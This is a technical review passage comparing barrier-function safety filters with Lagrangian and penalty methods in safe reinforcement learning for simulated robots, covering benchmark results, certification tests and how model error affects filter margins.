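The safety layer had the lowest cost of all methods on the drone and the three-joint arm, but on the ant its cost was almost six times that of unconstrained TRPO. Zhao and colleagues blame the ant result on the layer's linear prediction of the next cost, as in the Safety Gym experiment. USL doesn't assume linearity, and its cost on the ant was only slightly above TRPO's.

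Zhao and colleagues conclude that the layers do well on robot arms in both reward and safety. This is true of USL on the three-joint arm, where it kept 79% of TRPO's return at 36% of the cost. But on the six-joint arm, the safety layer earned half of TRPO's return at nearly the same cost (14.2 versus 15.0).

IPO probably performs poorly because GUARD sets the cost budget to zero. IPO's penalty depends on the logarithm of the budget minus the expected cost, which is defined only when the expected cost is below the budget. Cost is never negative, so it can't be below a budget of zero.

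How much return a Lagrangian method loses also depends on the task. The best result was on Defense with the six-joint arm, where TRPO-Lagrangian kept 92% of TRPO's return and reduced cost from 56.5 to 1.0. On the same task with the ant, cost fell from 46.2 to 1.6, largely because the ant no longer performed the task, and return dropped from 66 to −191.

Replacing fixed hazards with moving ones, called ghosts, tests the claim that cost-based methods need no model of the surroundings. When Zhao and colleagues did this for the walker, TRPO-Lagrangian's return barely changed (33.8 to 33.3) and its cost fell from 3.4 to 2.5. A barrier filter would have had to predict how both the ghosts and the walker move.

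No cost-based method reliably reached the target of zero violations. PCPO came very close on Push with the drone, at 0.005 per episode, but the legged robots typically incurred a cost of several units per episode.

The safety layer's unprotected first third of training also affects any comparison of training violations. On the three-joint arm, the safety layer's final policy had less than a quarter of TRPO-Lagrangian's cost. But over all of training, the safety layer accumulated 11.5 units of cost per 1,000 steps, about twice TRPO-Lagrangian's 5.7. A barrier filter that works from the first step would not have this handicap.

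GUARD is therefore good evidence that Lagrangian methods scale to complex robots better than learned cost predictions do. It doesn't show whether they beat barrier or safety-index filters, because it tested neither. The safety-index filter that kept the four-legged Doggo free of violations could query a simulator, while the two safety layers in GUARD could not.

Direct comparisons on complex robots are rare, partly because of the choice of test suite. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends Safe-Control-Gym as the most suitable benchmark for barrier methods, but that suite includes only simple systems.

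*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) begins to close this gap by using both a barrier filter and a Lagrangian method as baselines, on tasks that include a four-legged robot crossing uneven ground under height and velocity limits. The policy controls this robot through six accelerations, whereas GUARD's ant is controlled through eight joint torques. A barrier function is much easier to write for a body's motion than for the torques in its legs, so whether anyone can write one for a given robot may depend on which of these the policy controls.

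### Six tasks with the same cost signal

Zhang and colleagues tested whether model-free methods can meet state-wise constraints without task-specific design. All six tasks used a 0/1 cost and the same constraint threshold. An ant had to obey a speed limit, a cart had to balance a pole without letting it turn too fast, and a quadrotor had to follow a circle without leaving a rectangle. In the other three tasks, a point robot navigated a Safety Gym course, a robot arm pushed one cube while avoiding another, and a car drove in traffic.

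Their constraint applies to every state the agent visits, not to the average episode. Let Q_c(s, a) be the expected discounted cost from now on if the agent takes action a in state s. The constraint is

Q_c(s, a) ≤ δ.

Costs are never negative, so the expected cost t steps from now, discounted by γ^t, can't exceed the whole sum. The probability of a violation t steps ahead is therefore at most δ/γ^t. Zhang and colleagues set δ to 0.1. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, this limits the probability of a violation to 10% on the current step and 27% at 100 steps ahead. The constraint accounts for future violations, as a good barrier function does, but its guarantee is weak.

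They compared a safety layer, a Lagrangian method, FAC, their own method USL, and Recovery RL, which hands control to a separate recovery policy whenever the predicted risk is too high. They built all five on TD3, a general-purpose algorithm that learns from stored experience, and ran each with five seeds. The table shows the percentage of steps on which each final policy violated the constraint.

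| Task | TD3 (unconstrained) | Safety layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Cart and pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Quadrotor | 48.4 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Safety Gym point robot | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Robot arm | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
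| Car | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety layer and Recovery RL are less effective than the Lagrangian method and FAC. They too blame the linear prediction for the safety layer's weaker results, and they add that it predicts only one step ahead. They blame Recovery RL's weaker results on errors in the estimate of risk.

The results support this conclusion for FAC, which was safer than the safety layer on every task. The support is weaker for the ordinary Lagrangian method, which was the least safe of the five on the ant and much less safe than Recovery RL on the arm. The arm figure may be a copying error, since the safety layer and the Lagrangian method have the same mean and confidence interval (6.28 ± 4.44).

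USL had the lowest violation rate on five of the six tasks. It combines the two approaches by training the policy with a fixed penalty on predicted long-run cost, then correcting each proposed action in up to 20 small steps. On the ant task, 0.6% of steps were violations when both were used, compared with 5.1% with the penalty alone and 38.9% with the correction alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that the correction works only when the proposed action is already close to a safe one.

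GUARD describes only the correction part of USL, which may be why USL did much worse in GUARD's tests. USL's safety also came with a lower return on the Safety Gym task, less than half that of unconstrained TD3.

Cost-based methods are also fast once trained, because the agent only runs its policy network. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.5 milliseconds per action for the Lagrangian method and 2.5 for USL. Even for the simple point robot, the safety-index filter took over 100 times as long as the Lagrangian method. The two experiments used different hardware and software, but a difference this large matters for a robot that must act many times a second.

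### A barrier baseline that was not a filter

Ganai and colleagues included a method labelled "CBF", for control barrier function, among their baselines. It earned a low return and still had many violations on both of their Safety Gym tasks. The baseline wasn't a filter, so this result isn't direct evidence that cost-based methods outperform barrier-function filters.

It used the condition

ḣ(s) + ν·h(s) ≤ 0, with ν = 0.2,

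where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. Here h is the safety cost, so it is zero in every safe state and positive in every unsafe one. The condition requires h to shrink whenever it is positive, much as a safety index does. Ganai and colleagues put a multiplier on this condition and trained the policy to satisfy it, as they would with any other cost. Nothing checked or corrected an action before the robot carried it out, so the baseline was really a Lagrangian method with an unusual constraint.

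The choice of h also put the filter at a disadvantage. A useful barrier function falls as the robot approaches danger, as in the cart example. The h used here was zero throughout the safe set, so its value didn't change until the robot had already left the set. The poor results show that this h was a poor training signal, but not how a filter with a suitable barrier function would have performed.

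The barrier baseline had mixed results on other tasks. On a drone task and a robot-arm task, it had low returns but relatively few violations. On a task where a simulated cheetah had to run forwards, its returns were very low and its cost was an order of magnitude above the range of the plot.

Ganai and colleagues' own method, RESPO, is cost-based. It learns to estimate the probability that even the safest policy would violate the constraint from a given state. RESPO maximizes reward subject to zero future cost where that probability is low, and concentrates on reducing cost and returning to safety where it is high. It had the highest return of the safe methods on Safety Gym's car task, and the highest return with no violations by the final policy on the cheetah task.

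They also tested the simplest way to impose a state-wise constraint, which is to run PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero. Violations were low, but the return was close to zero. Ganai and colleagues explain that the multiplier quickly became so large that cost outweighed the reward. A zero budget is equivalent to a state-wise constraint in theory, but this problem is an obstacle to using it in practice.

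Giving every constraint a cost doesn't ensure that the agent satisfies the most important one. In another experiment, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time without hitting the walls, while staying neither too close together nor too far apart. PPO-Lagrangian and FAC gave each constraint its own multiplier, and with both methods the drones hit the wall. RESPO used a version of its objective that prioritized avoiding the walls. Its drones never hit them and broke the distance limits only briefly.

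### From an average cost to the worst step

A common complaint about cost-based methods is that a budget limits only an average. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) addresses this with SCPO, an extension of CPO that constrains the highest cost in an episode instead of the total.

CPO's theory works with sums, and a maximum is not a sum, so SCPO keeps track of the highest cost so far, M, and adds it to the state. On each step it counts only the amount by which the new cost exceeds that record:

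D = max(C − M, 0).

If the costs in an episode are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the running maximum rises by 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0. These increments add up to 0.5, the highest cost. SCPO can therefore limit the expected maximum with much the same method that CPO uses to limit an expected total.

This is a large improvement when the cost is 0 or 1. The maximum is then 1 in an unsafe episode and 0 in a safe one, so its expected value is the probability of an unsafe episode. SCPO can therefore distinguish the earlier policies A and B, which a Lagrangian method treats the same. The expected maximum is 1 for A, which has violations in every episode, and 0.01 for B, which has them in one episode out of 100.

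SCPO also comes with a bound on how far the expected maximum can exceed its limit after a policy update. For an episode of H + 1 steps, the bound allows an error of

2(H + 1)·ε·√(KL/2),

where KL measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and ε is the largest effect, in any state, of following the new policy for a single step. With 1,000 steps and the KL limit of 0.02 used in GUARD, the error can be 200 times ε. When the cost is 0 or 1, the expected maximum can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005. The guarantee is real, but for long episodes it may be too loose to be useful.

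The limit is also still an expectation. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that a policy can meet it and still produce occasional episodes with very high costs. Their method, ASCPO, takes the variance of the maximum into account and requires

mean + k × variance ≤ w,

where w is the highest acceptable cost and k sets how cautious the agent should be. If the variance is never less than ψ, the maximum stays below w with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1). For example, with a variance of 0.04 and k = 10, the probability is at least 80%. Raising it to 99% takes k of about 50, and the mean must then be at least 2 units below w.

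The variance helps when cost measures severity, such as how far the robot intrudes into a hazard, but adds little when cost is only 0 or 1. If p is the probability of an unsafe episode, the variance is p(1 − p), which the mean, p, already determines. With k = 10 and w = 0.1, ASCPO's condition requires p to be below about 0.009, and SCPO could impose the same requirement by lowering its cost limit.

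Zhao and colleagues report that ASCPO achieves high returns on high-dimensional locomotion tasks with fewer violations than existing methods. They don't promise zero violations, which they consider impossible to guarantee without a model.

Neither method prevents violations early in training. *Learn With Imagination* (2023), which builds on SCPO, adds a safety filter during training to address this. The filter replaces unsafe actions, but the violations those actions would have caused still count against the policy. The aim is for the policy to be safe by the time the filter is removed.

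## The case for combining them: a 2026 study of filters and multipliers on the same tasks

*Learn With Imagination* uses a filter as temporary protection while a cost-based policy learns. Other researchers propose keeping both parts permanently, with a barrier condition for each constraint that allows one and a cost with a multiplier for the rest.

The argument starts from the weaknesses of filters and multipliers. Zhang and colleagues point out that nothing in a trained policy network restricts the actions it outputs, so a policy trained on costs often breaks a hard constraint even after converging. Correcting actions has a different weakness, because the corrected action is acceptable but may not earn the most reward. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), finding a valid barrier function is also harder than using one, and a cost can cover the constraints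 that still lack a barrier function.

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron, 2026) provides most of the evidence for this view. It compares a filter, a fixed penalty and a multiplier on the same tasks, and then combines the filter with the multiplier. The current version replaces an earlier one, and Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron withdrew several of the earlier version's claims after an audit.

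### Ten tasks and one learning algorithm

The study has ten simulated tasks:

- Six come from Safe-Control-Gym. A cart with a pole (CartPole), a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane (2D) and a quadrotor that moves in all three dimensions (3D) each have to hold a position or follow a path.
- Two come from Safety-Gymnasium and involve running under a speed limit, with a two-legged walker and a robot called HalfCheetah.
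- Two more come from Safety-Gymnasium and involve navigation. A point robot must stay inside a boundary while it drives in circles (Point Circle 2) or runs down a corridor (Point Run 0).

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron trained four versions of SAC: one without protection, one with the filter, one with a fixed penalty on violations, and one with a multiplier whose budget allowed violations on 1% of steps. On each task, every version had five random seeds and the same number of training steps, which ranged from 200,000 for the 2D quadrotor to a million for the running robots. They also trained PPO with and without the filter. The filtered agents lost a little reward whenever the filter changed an action, which kept training from stalling.

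They first had to correct two settings in Safe-Control-Gym that made violations unavoidable. The suite started about a third of the 2D quadrotor's episodes, and two thirds of the 3D quadrotor's, outside the angle limit. The 3D quadrotor's figure-eight path also exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps. In the corrected version, every episode starts well inside the limits, and the path is small enough to follow without exceeding the speed limit.

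The filter predicts the next state with a Koopman model. Such a model describes the state by a longer list of features z, chosen so that a linear formula predicts their next values reasonably well:

z' ≈ Az + Bu,

where u is the action and A and B are matrices fitted to data. The list includes the original state variables, so a limit such as a minimum altitude is a linear function h of z. The filter requires

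h(Az + Bu) ≥ (1 − η)h(z) + ρ,

where ρ is the margin for model error. This is the barrier condition from the cart example with a margin added, and it is linear in the action. The filter can therefore find the nearest permitted action quickly, in less than 0.2 milliseconds per step on one processor core. If h is already negative, the condition only stops it from falling further and doesn't force the robot back into the safe set.

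Some limits need a second condition. A quadrotor's thrust changes its climb rate first and its altitude only later, so the filter can't affect a condition on altitude alone within a single step. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron add a condition on a weighted sum of the distance to the limit and that distance's rate of change. This condition serves the same purpose as the braking-distance term for the cart.

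Not every limit has a condition. Safe-Control-Gym scores a limit on every state variable, but the protected constraints are fewer:

- On CartPole, they are the cart's position and the pole's angle.
- On the 2D quadrotor, they are the minimum altitude and, for path tracking, the pitch angle.
- On the 3D quadrotor, they are the altitude, yaw angle and yaw rate when it holds a position, but only the minimum altitude when it tracks a path.

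On the running and navigation tasks, the conditions cover everything the environment scores. The study therefore measures safety by both the share of episodes that violate a protected constraint and the share of steps that violate any constraint.

### Violations during training

The filter reduced training violations on both tasks for which Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron give exact counts. The figures are violations of any scored constraint per 1,000 training steps.

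| Task | Filter | Penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, path tracking | 5.7 | 13.8 | 24.5 |
| CartPole, path tracking | 8.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 |

Over the 200,000 training steps on the 2D quadrotor, that comes to about 1,100 violations with the filter, 2,800 with the penalty and 4,900 with the multiplier. The multiplier had a budget of 1%, or 10 violations per 1,000 steps. It stayed close to this on CartPole but averaged almost two and a half times as many on the quadrotor.

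On CartPole the filter's advantage is modest, with about 29% fewer violations than the multiplier. The filter still allows many violations, whereas Cheng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues reported none during training with their filters. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron present the two tasks as cases where the barrier conditions cover every scored constraint, but their own list has no condition on the 2D quadrotor's speed, for example. Some of the remaining violations may therefore involve unprotected constraints, and others may come from errors in the model.

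The filter had no such advantage on two other tasks. On 3D path tracking, the filtered agent violated constraints about as often during training as plain SAC did, because the constraints it violated had no barrier condition. On the walker, the penalty led to the fewest violations.

These counts also leave out any violations that happened before the filter had a model. For the quadrotors, the model's data came from a fully trained SAC policy run with large random changes to its actions, and for CartPole it came from 50,000 steps of purely random actions. The cost-based methods don't need this earlier stage, but a team starting a filter from nothing on a real robot would have to add the violations from it, including those from training the SAC policy in the quadrotor case.

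### Results of the trained policies

The table compares how the finished policies perform with the filter and with the multiplier on the six Safe-Control-Gym tasks. "Unsafe episodes" are those that violate a protected constraint, and "violating steps" are those that violate any constraint.

| Task | Filter: return | Filter: unsafe episodes (%) | Filter: violating steps (%) | Multiplier: return | Multiplier: unsafe episodes (%) | Multiplier: violating steps (%) |
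|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, hold position | 136 | 0 | 0 | 136 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| CartPole, track path | 136 | 0 | 0 | 137 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| 2D quadrotor, hold position | 218 | 0 | 0 | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| 2D quadrotor, track path | 214 | 0 | 0 | 217 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 3D quadrotor, hold position | 223 | 0 | 6.3 | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| 3D quadrotor, track path | 213 | 0 | 12.6 | 204 | 0 | 0 |

On CartPole, the filter is clearly safer than the multiplier, with almost the same return. The multiplier's result on path tracking shows how an average constraint differs from a state-wise one. There, 0.3% of steps violated a limit, well within the budget of 1%, yet almost one episode in ten was unsafe.

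The ranking reverses on the 3D quadrotor. With the filter, the quadrotor never went below its minimum altitude, but during path tracking it broke a limit on velocity, angle or rotation rate in one step out of eight. The filter had no barrier conditions for these limits. The multiplier acted on a cost that covered all of them, and the violations disappeared.

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron count the filter's higher return on the 3D quadrotor as a success. The differences of about 5 and 9 points are consistent across seeds, but they are weak evidence for filtering. Plain SAC had returns of 222 and 212 on the same two tasks, practically the same as the filtered agent, and violated at least one limit on 7.0% and 12.2% of steps. On path tracking, the final filtered policy almost never needed a correction. It had a higher return than the Lagrangian agent because it could ignore limits that the Lagrangian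 agent obeyed.

The penalty also removed all violations on the quadrotors, but its returns were lower (192 on 3D path tracking). On CartPole, 6.0% of episodes were still unsafe in the position-holding task and 1.2% in the path-tracking task. These figures depend on the size of the penalty, which Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron varied in a separate test.

The filter also does not guarantee zero protected violations with every learner. With PPO in place of SAC, 2.8% of episodes were unsafe on 2D path tracking and 6.0% on each of the 3D tasks. Plain PPO also had 6.0% unsafe episodes on 3D path tracking.

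On the walker, the filter did worse than both the multiplier and the penalty, even though its barrier condition covered the only constraint. The filtered agent exceeded the speed limit on 2.4% of steps, compared with 1.3% for the multiplier and none for the penalty. Its return was also the lowest, at 2,540 compared with 2,835 and 2,697, respectively. On HalfCheetah, all three kept to the limit and earned similar returns. This filter has trouble with legged robots because its model predicts the effects of foot contact poorly.

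### Two tasks where every constraint has a condition

The 3D quadrotor results don't show how the filter compares when its barrier conditions cover everything the environment scores. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron added the two navigation tasks to test this, and they fixed the design before training any policies. In both tasks, the environment scores only the robot's position, and the barrier conditions describe exactly the boundary it uses.

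On Point Circle 2, the robot earns reward by driving in circles and must stay inside a square that extends 1.125 units from the centre in each direction. For each side, one condition requires the robot's distance from that side to be at least half its speed of approach. At 0.3 units from a side, for example, the robot may approach it at no more than 0.6 units per second.

| Method on Point Circle 2 | Return | Unsafe episodes (%) |
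|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 58.4 | 100 |
| Multiplier | 40.8 | 11.2 |
| Penalty | 37.6 | 3.2 |
| Filter (SAC) | 35.3 | 0 |
| Filter (PPO) | 30.8 | 0 |

This is the study's clearest evidence for filters, because differences in coverage can't explain it. However, the filtered SAC agent earned 13% less reward than the Lagrangian agent. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron attribute part of that gap to the Lagrangian agent's unsafe episodes, in which it gained reward by leaving the square. The speed restriction near the sides may account for some of the rest.

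The filter failed on Point Run 0, even though that task also has full coverage. The robot runs down a corridor one unit wide and can push only in the direction it faces, so it has to turn before it can push away from a wall. The filter looks only one step ahead and can't plan that sequence. On 10.6% of steps, no available action satisfied all the conditions. The filtered SAC agent was unsafe in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for the Lagrangian agent at almost the same return (838 and 834). The penalty reduced unsafe episodes to 6%, but with a return of 116 the robot barely ran. A complete set of barrier conditions is therefore not enough if satisfying them takes several coordinated actions.

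### Adding a multiplier to the filter

One remedy for the 3D quadrotor would be to write more barrier conditions. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron added conditions for yaw and pitch on path tracking. They also tried a condition on forward velocity, which required a more complicated model because the effect of pitching depends on the quadrotor's current state. That condition didn't hold, and 21% of episodes violated a protected constraint.

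The other remedy keeps the original filter and trains the policy inside it with a multiplier. The multiplier acts on the environment's full cost, including violations of the protected constraints, and has the same 1% budget as before. The table gives the results of both remedies on 3D path tracking.

| Method | Return | Unsafe episodes (%) | Violating steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for altitude only | 213 | 0 | 12.6 |
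| Filter for altitude, yaw and pitch | 200 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Multiplier | 204 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter for altitude, plus multiplier | 204 | 0 | 0 |

The extra barrier conditions reduced return more than the multiplier did and removed only about a third of the violations. This is good evidence for using the multiplier to handle constraints that are awkward to express as barrier conditions.

Across all six Safe-Control-Gym tasks, the combined method had no unsafe episodes and no violating steps (to one decimal place). Combining the methods reduced return only slightly. On CartPole path tracking, the combined method earned 132, compared with 136 for the filter alone and 137 for the multiplier alone. On 2D path tracking, it earned 214, compared with 217 for the multiplier alone.

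However, none of these six tasks needed both parts. On CartPole and the 2D quadrotor, the filter alone had no violations of either kind, and on the 3D quadrotor the multiplier alone had none. The combination's advantage is that it works on all six without anyone having to know beforehand which part will matter. A stronger test would be a task on which each part fails by itself, such as the walker or Point Run 0, but the combined experiment didn't include those. The two parts also have different guarantees, since the multiplier limits violations of the unprotected constraints only on average, even though the measured rate here was zero.

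Other studies have instead applied both approaches to the same constraint. Zhang and colleagues' USL, which trains with a fixed penalty and then corrects each action, did far better on the ant with both parts than with either alone. The gains were smaller on the quadrotor, where the final policy violated the constraint on 0.09% of steps with both parts, 0.49% with the penalty alone and 0.62% with the correction alone. The penalty alone matched the full method's return, while the correction alone lost about 12%. During training, the violation rates were 5.4%, 8.7% and 18.2%, in the same order, so on this task, too, the correction worked best on a policy that was already learning to avoid violations.

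Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) come closer to combining a filter with a multiplier in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. Their base algorithm is reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), a Lagrangian method. They ran it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a point robot and a car, using three seeds and a cost limit of zero. Gravity, friction, mass and other physical properties changed between episodes, and the agent had to infer them from the robot's recent motion.

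When the robot is near an obstacle, Kwon and colleagues' filter samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and reduces the predicted clearance by a margin based on recent prediction errors. It then picks at random among the safest actions that have clearance left. If no action has clearance left, it executes the one with the best score. The filter does not use a barrier function. Kwon and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that steers the policy away from actions with high expected long-run cost.

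Adding either the filter or the extra training term to RCPO lowered the violation rate, and adding both lowered it most while keeping returns competitive. The same pattern held when PPO-Lagrangian replaced RCPO. The rival algorithms had an advantage in the comparison because they received the true physical properties as input. But the study's own method also had an advantage, because the filter's model had already learned from a million steps collected by a trained policy, half as many as in the main training run.

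The guarantee is an average rate of violations, not a state-wise one. If the predictions stay within their error bounds on all but a fraction δ of steps, and no sampled action looks safe on a fraction ε of steps, the long-run violation rate is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ).

The study's δ is 2%. If ε is 5%, a value chosen here for illustration, the bound is 6.9% of steps. The filter also increased the running time per episode by 5% to 45%.

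In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) use a multiplier in training and a filter at execution for robot arms, but their condition concerns stability, and they measure tracking error. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists several methods that apply a multiplier to the barrier condition itself during training. Like the "CBF" baseline of Ganai and colleagues, that technique alone does not correct any action.

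### Adding a filter after training

A filter can also be added to a policy already trained by another method. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron examined this with a statistical test of whole episodes, which they call certification. The test is meant to establish that a policy violates a protected constraint in at most 5% of episodes, with at most a 5% chance of passing a policy that exceeds that rate.

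For a single fixed policy, the test consists of 300 fresh episodes. If the true risk were exactly 5%, about 15 of them would be unsafe on average, and 8 or fewer would occur less than 5% of the time. A policy with at most 8 unsafe episodes therefore passes. In symbols, k unsafe episodes out of n are few enough if

P(Binomial(n, 0.05) ≤ k) ≤ 0.05.

The test does not require the filter's model to be accurate, because it counts outcomes with the policy and the filter running together. It assumes that the robot will face the same conditions in use, and that neither the policy nor the filter will change after the test.

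A filter also requires choosing a margin. The procedure fixes a list of margins in advance, usually 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 times the calibrated value, and tests them in that order, each on 300 new episodes. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last margin that passed. If the first four margins produce 0, 2, 5 and 20 unsafe episodes and the fourth fails, the procedure certifies twice the calibrated margin and does not test the last two.

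Testing several margins doesn't raise the risk of a false certificate above 5%. To be certified at any margin that is too risky, a policy must pass the test at the earliest such margin on the list, and each policy has at most a 5% chance of doing so. On CartPole, the list started with the largest margin, which made the barrier conditions impossible to satisfy together, so every policy failed immediately. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron then used a second list that started at the calibrated margin, which raises the limit on the risk of a false certificate to 10% across the two attempts.

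The researchers applied the test to 120 policies trained without a filter, using plain SAC, SAC with a penalty or SAC with a multiplier, on the six Safe-Control-Gym tasks and the two running tasks. Of these, 78 passed without a filter and 114 passed with one added after training. The returns in the table are averages over the two running robots.

| Trained with | Certified without filter (of 40) | Certified with filter (of 40) | Running return without filter | Running return with filter |
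|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 12 | 35 | 7,267 | 543 |
| Penalty | 35 | 39 | 2,720 | 2,337 |
| Multiplier | 31 | 40 | 2,760 | 1,335 |

In a further 200 episodes for each certified policy, every filtered policy was unsafe at most 3.5% of the time. On CartPole and the quadrotors, adding the filter barely reduced return.

A certificate allows up to one unsafe episode in 20, so it is weaker than a state-wise guarantee. It also covers only protected constraints. All five filtered SAC policies for 3D path tracking earned a certificate, although they broke some unprotected limit on 12.6% of steps.

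On the running robots, the filter made plain SAC certifiable by slowing it down so much that it lost 93% of its return. Policies trained with a multiplier lost about half, and those trained with a penalty lost 14%. For policies trained with the filter from the start, adding a margin large enough to pass cut the return from 2,546 to 318 on the walker and from 2,710 to 1,878 on HalfCheetah. Their average return after certification was about 1,100, less than half that of the penalty-trained policies with the same kind of filter added afterwards. On these robots, the filter worked best when added to a policy that had already learned the speed limit from a cost signal.

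## How much the filter's advantage depends on a model

A filter has to predict what an action will do, whereas a penalty or a multiplier needs only the cost signal. In most comparisons the filter therefore has information that the cost-based methods lack, and some of its advantage may come from this. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* found that methods that started with prior knowledge about safe behaviour tended to be safer and collect more reward within a limited amount of training, which fits this explanation.

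### What information each filter had

The filters in these experiments relied on four kinds of knowledge. They are listed here by how much somebody has to supply before training, starting with the most:

1. Known equations of motion. Cheng and colleagues gave their filter a rough physical model and learned the rest during training. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, did the same with a filter that can also handle round obstacles, which a barrier function linear in the state cannot describe.
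2. A simulator that the filter can query before acting. The safety-index filter of Zhao and colleagues, the rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues and the temporary filter in *Learn With Imagination* all need one.
3. A model identified from data, such as the Koopman model of Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron.
4. A filter learned from experience, without equations or a simulator to query. The safety layers that did so badly on GUARD's ant are of this kind.

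This order is a poor guide to accuracy. Zhao et al. and Oh et al. tested their filters in the simulator the filters queried, so the predictions were essentially perfect. Cheng et al. deliberately used incorrect equations.

In the studies that compared them, cost-based methods had much less information than the filters. Cheng and colleagues and Emam and colleagues did not test any cost-based methods. In Zhao and colleagues' Safety Gym experiment, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had only the cost signal, while the safety layer also learned from a dataset collected beforehand. In Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's study, only the filter benefited from the data used to fit its model. Collecting those data added 10% to 20% to the number of training steps, not counting the steps used to train the policy that collected them.

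### Violations as the model improves

Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022) came closest to an experiment that varies model error in steps, in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*. They reimplemented the 2019 filter, in which a Gaussian process gradually learns what the equations leave out, and recorded violations as its estimate improved. They compared it with a filter that uses a disturbance observer, which predicts the state from the basic equations, measures the prediction error, and treats it as a disturbance that the next action must allow for. The observer requires no learning, and its error on the quadrotor was below 5% from the start.

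The table shows the violation rate in each quarter of the reported training period, which was 200 episodes for a simple wheeled robot and 2,000 for a 2D quadrotor.

| Robot and filter | First quarter (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) | Fourth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, Gaussian process | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Wheeled robot, observer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor, Gaussian process | 91.4 | 79.6 | 59.8 | 40.4 |
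| Quadrotor, Gaussian process, pretrained policy | 30.8 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 7.8 |
| Quadrotor, observer | 15.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The same design that had no violations on a pendulum failed most of the time on a quadrotor. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan attribute this to how the 2019 filter sets its margin, which is the Gaussian process's uncertainty multiplied by a constant chosen for the desired confidence level. They argue that this margin can underestimate the true error when data are scarce.

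The falling rates reflect the policy's learning as well as model error. Starting from a policy trained on the basic equations cut the quadrotor's first rate from 91.4% to 30.8%, although the filter still had to learn its model. Even the observer's accurate estimates didn't prevent early violations on the quadrotor. The researchers had chosen the quadrotor's barrier function by intuition and couldn't verify that the motors were strong enough to satisfy it.

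Emam and colleagues had no violations during training, but they tested only one size of model error per task. In the car-following task, for example, the other cars accelerated 10% harder than the equations predicted. Neither study included a cost-based method, so neither shows how inaccurate a model must be before a multiplier is safer than a filter.

### Why a margin calibrated on one policy fails on another

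A margin is meant to allow for model error. According to *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), the real next state satisfies the original barrier condition as long as the model overestimates the next value of h by no more than the margin. In the cart example, the filter required h' ≥ 0.15. With a margin of 0.02, the predicted value would have to be at least 0.17, and the original condition would still hold if the true value were 0.15.

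Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron set each margin at the 95th percentile of the model's errors on held-out data. They measured coverage, the share of steps on which the error stays within the margin. Coverage was 0.94 to 0.96, as intended, on new episodes of the policy that had collected the data. It fell as low as 0.03 on the quadrotors and 0.002 on HalfCheetah for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

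The cause was how they had collected the data. They had followed a common procedure of running a trained policy and adding a little random noise to its actions. With so little noise (weak excitation, in control terminology), the state almost entirely determines the action. In a typical case, only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. A regression then can't separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state.

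A model can fit its training data perfectly and still mislead the filter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the true rule is x' = x + u, and the data-collecting policy always chooses u = −0.5x. Every recorded step then satisfies x' = 0.5x. The rule x' = −u also fits these data perfectly, even though it has the sign of the action wrong. The two rules agree as long as the policy behaves as before, but a filter has to evaluate other actions. At x = 1 with u = 1, the true next state is 2, while the wrong rule predicts −1.

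Something similar happened on the 3D quadrotor. The fitted effects of the four motors on vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. In the model, speeding up the last motor would push the quadrotor down.

Three interventions support this diagnosis:

- Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron raised the noise from 0.02 to 0.3. The errors in the motor effects shrank to 0.1% on the 2D quadrotor and at most 25% on the 3D one. For the policies least like the data-collecting policy, coverage on the 3D quadrotor rose from between 0.17 and 0.52 to between 0.83 and 0.98.
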